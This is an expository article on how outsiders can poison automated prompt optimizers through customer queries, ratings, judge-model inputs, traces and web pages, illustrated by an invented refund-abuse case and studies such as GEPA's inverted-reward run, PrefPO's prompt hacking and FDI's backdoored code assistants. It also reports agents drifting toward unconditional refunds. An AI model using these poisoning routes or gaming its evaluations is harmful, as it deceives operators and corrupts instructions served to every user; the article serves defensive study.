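# Automated prompt optimization with untrusted feedback: how outsiders can steer the instructions, and what limits them

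## What a prompt optimizer does and whom it trusts

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites an AI system's instructions to raise a score. These systems run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. A company that uses such a model, for example to answer customers, usually writes a *system prompt* rather than changing the model itself. The system prompt is a text that the model receives before every user's message, and it sets out the task, tone, rules and exceptions. The model that receives these instructions is the *target model*. Small changes in wording can affect its performance considerably, and finding good wording by hand is slow, so since about 2022 researchers have used a second language model, the optimizer, to do it.

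An optimizer measures improvement with a *metric*, a rule or model that turns an answer into a number. Some metrics are a few lines of code that compare the answer with a reference. Others use a *judge model*, a language model that scores or criticizes answers, and others count users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The *optimization signal* is everything the optimizer reads before it changes the prompt: scores, critiques, ratings, reference answers and records of past runs.

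Researchers in a laboratory choose or produce all of that material, but in a deployed product some of it may come from customers, hired raters or outside services that the company may know very little about. Anyone who can add to this material has some influence over instructions that are later used for everyone. Researchers have been measuring that influence since October 2025.

### One turn of the cycle

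The operator first collects a batch of queries, either test questions or requests from real users. The target model answers each one under the current prompt. A metric, a judge model or a person attaches feedback to each answer. The optimizer then receives the current prompt, the queries, the answers and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. Software runs the target model under the new prompt, compares the scores of the two prompts, and keeps or discards the new one. The next round starts from whichever prompt was kept.

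Write p for the current prompt, q for a query, a for the target model's answer, f for the feedback on that answer and O for the optimizer. With n queries in the batch, the proposal p′ is

p′ = O(p, {(q₁, a₁, f₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ, fₙ)})

The test afterwards is an *update gate*, which a change must pass before it takes effect. The simplest gate replaces prompt p with p′ if p′ has a higher average score, and otherwise keeps p.

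Other papers describe the cycle in much the same way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines the update of any self-improving agent as a function of its current state, the record of its run and the feedback it received. *PromptOps* (2026) applies the cycle to the prompts of judge models and lets the optimizer draw on an accumulated history instead of a single batch. Its feedback can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a written comment.

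Implementations differ in what they show the optimizer and how they test the result. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) shows it only the examples that were answered wrongly. These come from a training set containing half of the 100 to 300 examples. The other half form a validation set, used to choose between candidate prompts, and a separate test set is kept for the final measurement. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows the optimizer a record of the run, a score and textual feedback, and accepts a candidate only if it improves the score on the small batch that prompted the change.

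All of this reaches the optimizer as text. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) prints one such request in full. The request contains the original prompt, descriptions of the task and of the evaluator's task, a series of inputs, outputs and evaluations, the feedback on each, and an instruction to return a single new prompt. Tags separate the parts, but no field records who wrote an input or a comment, or how much to trust it.

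How much of this a human sees depends on the operator. OpenAI's developer guide *Self-Evolving Agents* uses the example of an agent that summarizes regulatory documents for drug makers. The optimization loop takes thumbs up and down from human reviewers, or scores from a judge model, and combines the test results into one overall score. It runs until that score passes a target (the guide suggests 0.8) or it runs out of retries (for example, ten). A version that reaches the target replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for the next round. If the retries run out first, engineers get an alert. A poisoned change that scores well would not trigger that alert.

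### Who can write each part

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, distinguish two ways into the cycle. User requests or tasks enter the optimizer's data through the *query channel*, and judgments of the answers enter it through the *feedback channel*. Their attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior) or the optimizer's code. The formula shows where such an attacker can still influence the cycle.

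| Element | Who writes it | How an outsider can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt p | The operator at first, afterwards the optimizer | Through every earlier round |
| Query q | Developers, or users if the operator draws on live traffic | By sending requests |
| Answer a | The target model | Through the query, and through any document or web page the model reads while answering |
| Feedback f | Users, hired raters, experts, a judge model or an outside scoring service | By rating and commenting, by taking over the service, or by placing text where a judge model will read it |
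| Test queries and their scores | The operator, sometimes from the same traffic | By the same routes, if the test data come from the same source |

Privacy makes the query channel harder to monitor. Zhao and colleagues point out that a vendor may optimize on customers' requests without letting its staff read them, so the staff see only the overall result. A takeover of the feedback channel can be even harder to notice, because a bare score of 0.9 from a hijacked service looks the same as one from an uncompromised service.

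The operator chooses who gives feedback, and can choose cautiously. OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* advises developers who lack expertise in the subject to have an expert write the ratings and critiques. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* documents a tool that reads Good/Bad ratings, written critiques and the results of automatic graders, and it recommends detailed, specific critiques. (OpenAI scheduled the platform behind the dataset version of that tool to shut down on November 30, 2026.) A detailed critique from a known expert is the best feedback an optimizer can get. But detail also gives a stranger more control, because a comment can name a rule to remove, while a thumbs-down conveys only displeasure.

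### An invented example: refunds without checks

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant. Its system prompt requires the assistant to ask for an order number and confirm the purchase before approving a refund. Every night an optimizer reads ten rated conversations and proposes a new prompt.

Tonight six customers gave a thumbs-up. One gave a thumbs-down because a reply about a delivery was five paragraphs long, and another because a reply about a warranty was vague. The last two conversations come from one person, using two accounts, who wants the shop to pay refunds without checking anything. Each time, the assistant asked for an order number, the person had none, and the assistant declined the refund. The person then left a thumbs-down and a complaint about pointless bureaucracy.

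The optimizer receives ten triples, four of them failures. Two of the failures are isolated, and the other two appear to share a cause, the refund check. The batch doesn't show that the two accounts are linked or that the refusals were correct. If the optimizer's task is to find general lessons, the refund check is the most general one available.

Suppose the optimizer drafts two candidate prompts. Both tell the assistant to keep delivery replies short and to quote the warranty terms. Rewrite A leaves the refund check unchanged, while Rewrite B tells the assistant to approve refunds promptly and not to burden customers with requests for proof. The ten customers will not come back to rate new answers, so the shop uses a judge model to predict, from each customer's rating and comment, whether the new answer would have satisfied that customer.

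| Conversations | Old prompt | Rewrite A, keeps the check | Rewrite B, drops the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six satisfied customers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Delivery question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warranty question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two refund demands without an order | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfied, out of ten | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Rewrite B wins, and the gate has worked as designed. If m of the n ratings depend on dropping a rule, no prompt that keeps the rule can score above 1 − m/n, which is 0.8 here. Rewrite B costs the shop money, but the ratings don't reflect that loss.

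Two ratings in a thousand would matter far less than two in ten, but a batch of ten is realistic. Zhao and colleagues ran their optimizer on batches of that size, and Agrawal and colleagues say theirs can often turn just a few runs into a large gain. An optimizer that learns a lot from a few examples presumably also learns a lot from a few bad ones. A determined person could also contribute more than two conversations.

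A capable optimizer might leave the refund rule alone because shops have reasons for such rules, and in the October 2025 experiments an optimizer did sometimes add caution that nobody had requested. Such caution seems more likely with obviously dangerous requests than with one company's refund policy, because the optimizer may have no information about the policy's purpose.

An agent can drift toward refunds even without an attacker. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored the scores and comments it received and consulted them in later conversations. Over 100 rounds, the agent came to prefer issuing a refund whatever the customer had written. The agent changed through its memory rather than through an optimizer, and a language model played the customer, so the result is little evidence of how often this would happen in real shops. But the mechanism is the same as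 in the example, because the agent was guided by past approval instead of the interests of the business.

Honest users' ratings also undervalue checks such as asking for an order number, which is a kind of clarifying question. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in production, found that users often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and instead react to the final, concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favored long replies over clarifying questions. The developers concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct training target and kept them as one additional score for ranking candidate answers. They were training model weights, but the bias is in the ratings, so it would also affect a prompt optimizer that used them.

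A new prompt can also raise the average while making some answers worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counts the answers that a new prompt corrects (R) and the answers that it breaks (G). The average reflects only R − G, while R + G is the number of answers whose correctness changed. On 49 test questions about the law of hearsay, with GPT-4o-mini as the target model, optimization corrected eight answers and broke nine. Accuracy on the validation set, which is used to select the prompt, had risen by 12 percentage points, so a gate based on that average would have accepted the prompt. The test sets were small, each setting was run once, and there was no attacker. Counting broken answers would not have protected the shop, because Rewrite B breaks none of the ten. The batch contains no false refund claim that the judge expects the assistant to refuse, so someone would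 have to add one.

### How this differs from prompt injection and from poisoned training data

*Prompt injection* is the better-known attack on language models. Someone places text in a message or document the model will read, and the model follows that text instead of the operator's instructions. The person in the example could try to get a refund from the assistant this way. If it worked, they would get one refund, and the assistant would be unchanged for the next customer.

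*Poisoning* means placing material in the data a system learns from so that the system learns what the attacker wants. When the optimizer adopts Rewrite B, the changed rule reaches every later customer and stays after the attacker has left. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) distinguishes an injected user message, which compromises the answer to that input or similar ones, from a poisoned system prompt, which can affect all later interactions. The attacker in that paper has to get at the system prompt directly, for instance through a software vulnerability or a tampered library, or by distributing an application that already contains the bad prompt. An attacker doesn't need this access if an optimizer reads public feedback, because the optimizer has permission to edit the prompt and makes the change itself.

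In exchange, the attacker gives up some precision. An injection lets them choose the exact words the target model reads, but through the optimizer they supply only evidence. They don't directly control whether the optimizer draws the intended conclusion, how it phrases the new rule, or whether the rule passes the gate.

Poisoned training data also persist and reach everyone, but they act on the weights. Rando and Tramèr, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), studied an attacker among the people whose preferences train a model. The attacker adds a secret trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. If the attack succeeds, the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then produces harmful text on demand. Nobody can find this backdoor by reading the weights like a document, and removing it generally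 requires more training.

A prompt optimizer changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone, so a person can read the result, compare it with yesterday's version and restore that version if necessary. Even a hidden condition would have to be written out in the prompt. This helps the defender, provided that someone looks. OpenAI tells users of its optimizer to review every new prompt by hand before production, since a prompt that is better in general can be worse on specific inputs. A reviewer at the shop might still approve a sentence about quick and friendly refunds. And if the shop restores the old prompt but leaves the two conversations in the data, tomorrow's run may produce Rewrite B again.

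### Two kinds of harm

An attacker may want the assistant to do something its operator forbids, or may want it to stop being useful. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. In these terms, wrong or unsafe behavior is a loss of integrity, and loss of useful behavior is, broadly, a loss of availability.

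Guo and Cai make a similar division for system prompts. Their examples include an emotion classifier that becomes less accurate and an assistant that answers a request for a dental clinic with phishing links. Their formal definition is looser. It requires only that the poisoned prompt produce different answers from the original for some set of user messages, which any honest edit would also do. Whether a change is an attack or an improvement therefore depends on whose purpose it serves, and comparing outputs is not enough to determine that.

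The refund case is an example of the first kind of harm. For the second, suppose a competitor of the same shop opens many conversations about warranties and rates every answer down, even the correct ones. The optimizer treats these answers as failures and writes a rule that sends all warranty questions to the staff. The complaints stop and the score goes up, but the assistant no longer answers questions it used to answer well. A test set with warranty questions and trusted reference answers would reveal this loss, while one drawn from the same ratings would show an improvement.

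## The optimizers of 2022 to 2025 and what each one reads

The earliest of these optimizers worked with little more than a score for each prompt they tried. Later ones also read written criticism, and later still, full records of what the system had done. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) describes this as a shift from searching through candidate texts to revising a text based on evidence from past runs. Richer evidence let the optimizers improve a prompt with fewer trials, but it also means that more of the text they read can come from people the developers don't know.

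### APE, OPRO and DSPy: scores and copied examples

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) and OPRO (Optimization by Prompting, 2023) use a language model to generate candidate prompts, then measure how well each one works. APE ranks its candidates with a scoring model. OPRO shows the language model earlier prompts with their accuracy and asks for a better one. The optimizer generated those earlier prompts, so an outsider who can only falsify scores can make a bad prompt look good but can't write one. Outside text could enter through the example questions and answers that define the task, if a developer took them from customer traffic. Both methods have to treat those answers as correct because they have nothing else to measure accuracy against.

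DSPy (2023) is a programming framework. The developer writes an application as a series of model calls and supplies a metric, and DSPy searches for prompts that score well on it. One of its optimizers, used for comparison in *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), builds the prompt out of examples. It runs the application on training questions, keeps the runs whose answers pass the metric, and tries random selections of up to eight of them. The best selection goes into the prompt, together with the model's reasoning.

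No optimizer model rewrites these examples, so an outsider's text could reach the target model word for word. If a customer's question led to a passing run, that question may end up in the prompt for every later customer. The metric checks only the answer, and the method treats a run with a correct answer as a good example in all other respects. A reviewer can recognize a copied question more easily than a rule that an optimizer has paraphrased.

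### TextGrad: criticism passed backwards

When engineers train a neural network, they calculate a gradient for each weight, a number that shows in which direction to change the weight to reduce the error. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the network. TextGrad imitates this procedure with sentences in place of numbers. In the simplest case, a target model M answers question q under prompt p, and a judge model J evaluates the answer. With O for the optimizer again, one update takes five model calls:

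1. a = M(p, q). The target model answers.
2. e = J(a). The judge model evaluates the answer.
3. c₁ = O(a, e). The optimizer explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation.
4. c₂ = O(p, a, c₁). The optimizer explains how the prompt should change to produce such an answer.
5. p′ = O(p, c₂). The optimizer writes a new prompt that takes the criticism into account.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example feeds customers' comments into step 2. The customer with the delivery question complains about five paragraphs of text. Step 3 turns this into advice to give the delivery date first, step 4 notes that the prompt sets no limit on length, and step 5 adds a rule about short replies. The complaint about the refund check would go through the same steps. The new rule might contain none of the customer's words, so a reviewer who searched the prompt for outside text would not find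 any.

An outsider's text can enter the optimizer's own prompt at two points in this procedure. The request in step 4 quotes the conversation with the target model, which normally includes the user's question. The requests in steps 3 to 5 also contain the evaluation or the criticism derived from it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state one assumption, that current language models can reason about the individual parts of the system they are improving. They make no provision for dishonest comments. Their prompt experiments didn't need one, because the questions and correct answers came from standard test collections.

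In those experiments GPT-4o criticized and rewrote the prompt of the weaker GPT-3.5. Each of the 12 rounds used three examples, and a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on a validation set. Accuracy on a counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy's copied examples. On grade-school mathematics problems both methods raised accuracy from 72.9% to 81.1%.

When an application makes several model calls, TextGrad repeats the backward steps for each one. It collects criticism of each component's output from every later component that used it. A complaint about the final answer can therefore change the prompt of a much earlier search step that the person who complained never saw.

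### Trace and GEPA: records of the whole run

Trace, which Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan published in 2024, gives its optimizer a record of the execution along with feedback on the result. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, puts it in the same class as TextGrad because both use natural-language feedback to improve a system of fixed structure. If one step of the application fetched a web page, the record may include the page's text, and whoever wrote the page has then written part of the optimizer's prompt. Trace depends on the record being an accurate guide to what went wrong, but a record can accurately reproduce a false statement from the page.

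GEPA (Genetic-Pareto, 2025) combines such records with written feedback. It also keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single current one. Agrawal and colleagues divide the training data into a part for learning and a part for selecting among candidates. One update then proceeds as follows:

1. The software draws a parent from the pool, and chooses which of the application's prompts to change.
2. It runs the application on a small batch of learning examples, three in the published experiments, and records inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
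3. A feedback function returns a score and a text for each run, for instance a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that the application failed to find.
4. The optimizer reads all of this along with the current prompt, and writes a new one.
5. The software repeats the same batch with the new prompt. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and the software tests it on all the selection examples.

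The choice of parent in step 1 doesn't simply favor the highest average. A prompt qualifies if it achieves the best score on at least one selection example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some. Here is an invented pool of three prompts and four selection examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
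| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

C drops out because A is at least as good everywhere. A is among the best on three examples and B on two. The chance of being drawn as the parent is proportional to these counts, so B is drawn 40% of the time. This rule preserves unusual ideas. In the paper's tests on four tasks with a small open model, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when only the best prompt could be a parent.

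It could also preserve a poisoned rule. If example 4 came from an outsider and only B satisfies it, B keeps producing descendants despite its poor average. GEPA returns the prompt with the best average at the end, so it wouldn't return B, but it might return a descendant that combined B's bad rule with A's strengths. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this.

GEPA lets outside text reach the optimizer in more ways than the earlier methods do. The record may contain what a tool or a website returned, and the feedback may contain explanations by human graders, which the GEPA paper recommends using where they exist. In an experiment on writing programs for AMD chips, the feedback function used the compiler's error messages to find relevant passages in technical manuals, then passed those passages to the optimizer. This is a sensible use of manuals, but anyone who can edit a document that such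 a search retrieves can insert text that the optimizer will read.

GEPA's standing instruction tells its optimizer model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" in the answers and feedback and to write it into the new prompt, because the assistant might not have access to it later. It doesn't tell the model to check whether a fact is true or who supplied it. That was reasonable for GEPA's benchmarks, where the feedback came from the researchers' own evaluation code. In a deployed product, a customer's false claim about the shop's returns policy would look like the kind of fact the optimizer is told to save.

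Richer evidence helps considerably, at least in the GEPA paper's own comparison. With GPT-4.1 Mini on six tasks, the average score was 53.0 without optimization, 56.3 with Trace, 58.7 with MIPROv2 (a later DSPy optimizer that combines instructions with examples), 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. A developer who withholds text from the optimizer for safety may give up part of that gain.

### The run with the reward inverted

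Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's score, so that a prompt ranked higher the fewer problems the target model solved. The optimizer could add unrelated material such as trivia, but it could not contradict the task or remove information needed to solve it. They ran the search on problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They then placed the resulting instruction before each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and had GPT-5 Mini attempt each problem five times. Accuracy fell from 76% with the ordinary prompt to 10%, even though the new prompt still contained the task description and the required answer format.

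The drop is probably weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability. The authors found that most responses ended with the placeholder from the format rule instead of an actual answer, so the model may have solved many of the problems without reporting the results. They attribute the missing answers to the combination of distracting facts and a strict format, not to the format rule alone.

The experiment shows that the same search that finds helpful instructions will find harmful ones if they score higher. The harmful instruction can be hard to recognize because it consists of true statements and a correct task description.

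The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could do this. The researchers controlled the score on every example, whereas a dishonest customer might control two ratings in ten. They also didn't have to get past an update gate that used honest scores. Any test against correct answers would have revealed a fall of 66 percentage points, and a human reader would presumably have noticed that trivia didn't belong in a mathematics prompt.

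### Numbers, preferences and free text

How much an outsider can influence the instructions depends partly on the form of the feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers, carries at most one bit of information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Fifty words of English contain very roughly 250 bits, using the common estimate of one bit per letter.

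| Feedback | What it can convey | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | How good an answer was, without the reason | Recompute it, if the metric is a program and the answer is on file |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two answers was better | Show the same two answers to someone else |
| Free text | Reasons, alleged facts, proposed rules | Read it and verify each claim, which may take an expert |

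But who writes the candidate prompts matters more than how much information the feedback carries. An outsider who supplies scores or preferences can only influence the choice among prompts that someone else has written, while one who supplies free text can suggest what the next prompt says. A false score can still do serious damage if one of the candidates is already bad, as Rewrite B was in the refund example. And as with the hijacked scoring service, a reader who sees only a number has no reasoning to check.

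Few methods use preferences alone. POHF (2024) comes close. It starts with a ready-made pool of prompts and uses people's preferences between outputs to choose among them, so a dishonest voter can at worst promote a prompt the developer supplied. PDO (2025) replaces the people with a judge model.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) draws two prompts from a pool and runs both. A judge model compares the outputs against written criteria, without seeing the prompts. It states a preference and also writes feedback, which the optimizer uses to revise the losing prompt. An outsider's text could therefore reach the judge in a question or an output, and reach the optimizer in the judge's paraphrase. Hiding the prompts makes the judge assess the outputs instead of the prompts' wording, but it doesn't protect against misleading outputs.

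PrefPO also depends on the judge being able to identify the better output, and sometimes it can't. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, accuracy was 82% when the judge was given the correct answers and 68% when it wasn't. Adding training examples didn't improve accuracy without the answers.

Singhal and colleagues also looked for *prompt hacking*, meaning prompts that satisfy the evaluation but distort the task. One prompt changed a requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's, even though nobody was attacking the optimizers. It also flagged 12.8% of the unoptimized prompts, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate. The researchers suspect that preferences encourage more cautious edits, but PrefPO differs from TextGrad in other ways too, and they didn't isolate the cause.

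The form of the feedback also affects how much a reviewer has to read. On instruction-following tasks, TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length on average, and PrefPO's to 4.7 times. Sixteen researchers and engineers rated a sample of the prompts for readability, clarity and ease of maintenance, and agreed with each other only slightly. A security review is harder because the reviewer has to decide whether a plausible rule should be in the prompt.

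### Does written criticism behave like a gradient?

In December 2025, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, by Melcer, Chen and colleagues, tested whether prompts respond to false critiques the way weights respond to wrong labels in training. A wrong label pushes the weights in the wrong direction, and many wrong labels push them further, so the effect of a false critique would be fairly predictable if TextGrad's analogy were accurate. The tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators.

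In one set of runs, the optimizer received a wrong reference answer for every training question. Accuracy on new questions didn't fall significantly in any of the three tasks. Leaving out the reference answers reduced accuracy, but only on the logic puzzles and only without a validation test. In a longer run of 100 steps with consistently wrong answers, the optimizer did not learn those answers. A single request for a better prompt worked about as well as the separate backward steps in most settings.

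Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimization mostly teaches the target model general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to a length limit, and rarely anything from a particular question. One of their case studies shows that false feedback can still do harm.

A target model answered "unknown" to every puzzle in a batch. For one puzzle, a judge model's feedback stated that all three characters definitely told the truth, although the status of one was impossible to determine. The optimizer generalized from this feedback and added a rule to the prompt that such puzzles always have definite answers. The rule was false, but it raised the score because "unknown" was rarely the right answer in that test.

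A training set full of wrong answers left accuracy about the same because the answers had no believable lesson in common. One false remark did suggest such a lesson, which happened to agree with the score, and it became a rule. An attacker would try to write feedback like that remark, and the two refund complaints are examples. The effect of a false critique depends on whether the optimizer can generalize from it and whether the resulting prompt passes the test. The share of false data alone is a poor guide to either.

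The experiments covered only one model and had no deliberate attacker. The settings with a validation test had five runs each, which gave only a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect of wrong labels. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes TextGrad as highly prone to overfitting, with prompts that focus on individual cases after several rounds, but Melcer and colleagues saw no sign of this in 100 steps. If this does happen with other models or tasks, a single outsider's case would be more likely to affect the prompt.

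### GEPA and SkillOpt in 2026

By 2026 researchers were applying the same methods to *skills*, stored instruction files that an agent loads for a type of task. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presented an optimizer that reads the agent's messages, tool calls, observations, command outputs and final answers, together with feedback from an automatic checker. It then proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements to the skill file. The new file takes effect only if it scores strictly higher than the current one on separate selection tasks. The optimizer also reads recently rejected edits so that it doesn't repeat them.

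Yang and colleagues report that SkillOpt matched or beat every competing method, including GEPA and TextGrad, in all 52 combinations of model, task and software environment they tried. With GPT-5.5 in direct chat, it raised average accuracy by 23.5 points compared with using no skill. The finished skill files had only 300 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) after one to four accepted edits, which makes them much easier to review than TextGrad's longest prompts.

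SkillOpt reads its records in batches because a single run often leads to an anecdotal fix, while a recurring error points to a real gap in the procedure. This is a good rule when the runs are independent, but one person with several accounts can make an error recur, and SkillOpt prioritizes correcting failures over preserving what already works. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out that the gate will adopt even an edit that serves a harmful objective if the judge counts that objective as success.

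Other optimizers still learn from single runs. *TeleTune* (2026) improves an agent's skills by comparing its predictions with recordings of what users did. In one recording, a user ran a search with a filter field empty, where the model had filled in a name. From this case the optimizer wrote a general instruction to run the filter instead of guessing a value, and the gate accepted it. The rule seems useful, but the case also shows that one user's behavior can be enough to change the instructions.

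An independent test in October 2026 produced more mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two open models on their own hardware. GEPA raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4% with one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% with the other. The second model's gain came mainly from complete, correctly formatted answers, which fits Melcer and colleagues' explanation. Neither optimizer improved on a minimal prompt for questions that require combining several documents.

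The same study examined how far one can trust the gate. If an optimizer tests k candidates on the same n examples and keeps the best, some of the apparent gain is luck. When no candidate is really better than the original, the expected gain of the winner is roughly

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two prompts' scores on a single example. In one SkillOpt run, n was 50, k was 20 and σ was 0.24, which gives 8.3 percentage points. The observed gain on the selection examples was 6 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4. The formula is an approximation, since successive candidates resemble each other. But it means that an edit with no benefit for the task, including one that an outsider's data inspired, can pass a small test by chance, and each further attempt gives it another opportunity.

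## How outsiders' data reach the optimizer in deployed systems

Most published tests of prompt optimizers use standard sets of questions with known answers. A company with a deployed assistant has more relevant data in its own logs, which show what customers ask and where the assistant fails. Those logs contain text from customers, hired raters and every web page the assistant opened.

### From production records to a new prompt

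MLflow is an open-source platform for testing and monitoring applications built on language models. Its guide *Optimize Prompts* lists GEPA as one of two optimizers. The developer supplies inputs, expected answers and one or more scorers, which may be judge models. GEPA reads these along with *traces*, records of each run that include the reasoning and the tool calls. It then returns a new version of the prompt. The guide describes no step in which a person has to approve the new version.

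Whether customers get the new version depends on how the application loads its prompt. If the code names a fixed version number, the prompt stays the same until a developer edits the code. If the code refers to a label such as "production", a running application picks up the new version as soon as someone moves the label, according to MLflow's *Prompt Engineering Lifecycle*. The code can also load whichever version is newest.

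Databricks' commercial MLflow service registers optimized prompts automatically, and its sample code loads the newest version, according to *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*. An application that did both would start using a new prompt before anyone had read it. MLflow highlights the differences between versions, so a review would take little effort, but the developer has to decide to do one. OpenAI recommends a review, but its example of a self-improving agent doesn't require one.

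Databricks also describes how production records become test data. The application saves a trace of every interaction, including customers' thumbs up and down. Judge models score the traces, and developers look for patterns among those with low scores. Developers can optionally send a sample to experts before they select good and bad traces for a dataset. Microsoft, whose cloud also offers the service, lists a review of the labels as a separate step before optimization.

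In a 2025 example notebook, Databricks fills the column for expected answers with the agent's own outputs and tells developers to correct them. If they don't, the optimizer will treat the agent's answers as correct, including any that a customer or web page manipulated.

MLflow's guide also shows how much a single record can contribute to the optimized prompt. Its example prompt sorts sentences from medical papers into five sections, and the optimizer learns from 20 labeled sentences. One of them begins with the word "Results" and says what a study's results will provide, but it is labeled "conclusions". The optimized prompt contains a rule for this kind of sentence and a shortened quotation of it, although none of the other 19 sentences supports the rule. An outsider who controlled that record could presumably have changed the rule by changing the label, though this is an illustration in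 a manual and not an experiment.

MLflow's other optimizer, metaprompting, has a mode that reads no data and only reorganizes the prompt according to general good practice. Outsiders can't influence this mode, but it can't learn from the product's failures either.

### Eight channels

An outsider's access depends on which records the operator collects. Practice varies between companies, especially in who checks the data.

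| Channel | Who can write to it | What it costs them | Who normally looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and conversations | Any customer | An account and some time | Staff who open individual records, unless privacy rules forbid it |
| Thumbs up and down | Any customer | One click per answer | Staff who watch the totals |
| Paid annotators' labels | Anyone the operator or its contractor hires | Getting the job, which pays | A supervisor or second annotator, if there is one |
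| Outside scoring service | Its employees, or someone who breaks in | A break-in or a dishonest employee | Often nobody, since only a number arrives |
| Text that a judge model reads | Whoever wrote the request or influenced the answer | One message | Often nobody, since the judge replaces a human reader |
| Web pages and tool outputs in traces | Authors of pages, reviews or emails that the agent reads | Publishing the text and getting the agent to open it | Developers who investigate failed runs |
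| Public task collections | Contributors and maintainers | A contribution that the curators accept | The curators, before publication |
| Records from other users' agents | Anyone whose agent feeds the shared pool | Running an agent | The operator of the pool, if anyone |

Outsiders can reach requests and votes most easily. The detailed measurements for votes come from experiments that trained model weights, so they only partly apply to prompt optimizers.

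### Conversations that nobody may read

If privacy rules keep a vendor's staff from reading customers' requests, as in the case from Zhao and colleagues, the staff could still read the new prompt. But the optimizer may have copied phrases from the requests into the prompt, as it did with the medical sentences, so the prompt might contain text the staff aren't allowed to see. If the vendor therefore restricted access to the prompt, its staff would have only the score. Removing personal details from the requests before optimization would reduce this conflict, but it wouldn't remove a hostile instruction that contains no such details.

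Some operators also look for feedback inside the conversation, for example when a customer writes that an answer was wrong. The customer's message is then both query and feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini search for such feedback in conversations they had labeled by hand. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it marked was feedback. An operator that automates this step will miss many honest complaints and treat some ordinary messages as judgments.

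### Poisoned corrections to code assistants

Code assistants were an early target because they collect detailed reactions. A programmer may accept a suggestion, reject it or correct it, and the corrected code can help the next programmer. In *FDI* (feedback data injection), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) identified seven components of such assistants that can learn from these reactions, and attacked two of them.

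The first attack, which involved no training, targeted Jigsaw, a research assistant that writes code for a data-analysis library. Jigsaw stores users' corrections and, for each new request, adds the four most similar ones to the prompt. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-3.5 and submitted 94 corrections containing malicious comments. The system's filters rejected broken code, large edits and near-duplicates, but 88 of the 94 passed.

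The researchers then sent 340 requests as ordinary users. Depending on the search method, 176 or 218 of these retrieved at least one malicious correction. The harmful output appeared in only 0.6% to 8.8% of answers, so most requests that retrieved a malicious correction did not produce it. In a separate test, all four stored examples in the prompt carried the same spam message or link, and the model copied it in 95% to 97% of cases. Repetition caused the higher rate, and it might have a similar effect on an optimizer that looks for recurring patterns.

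This result applies fairly directly to optimizers that copy past runs into the prompt, such as the DSPy method. In Jigsaw, a bad example affected only similar requests, whereas an optimizer that puts the example into a fixed system prompt would include it in every user's requests.

The second attack targeted a small code model trained on simulated feedback in five rounds. Nine malicious samples among the 85,082 in the last round were enough to plant three backdoors, which worked in 21% to 69% of tests. Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts to supply the same share of feedback in a system with 100,000 contributing users, assuming each account produces the same amount. At $100 a year for a subscription, the attack would cost about $1,000.

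When the same share of poisoned data arrived in the first round, four rounds of honest data removed all three backdoors. With 1% poison, two of the three still worked more than 90% of the time. In a written prompt, by contrast, a bad rule stays until the optimizer or a person deletes it, and the optimizer tends to keep rules that score well.

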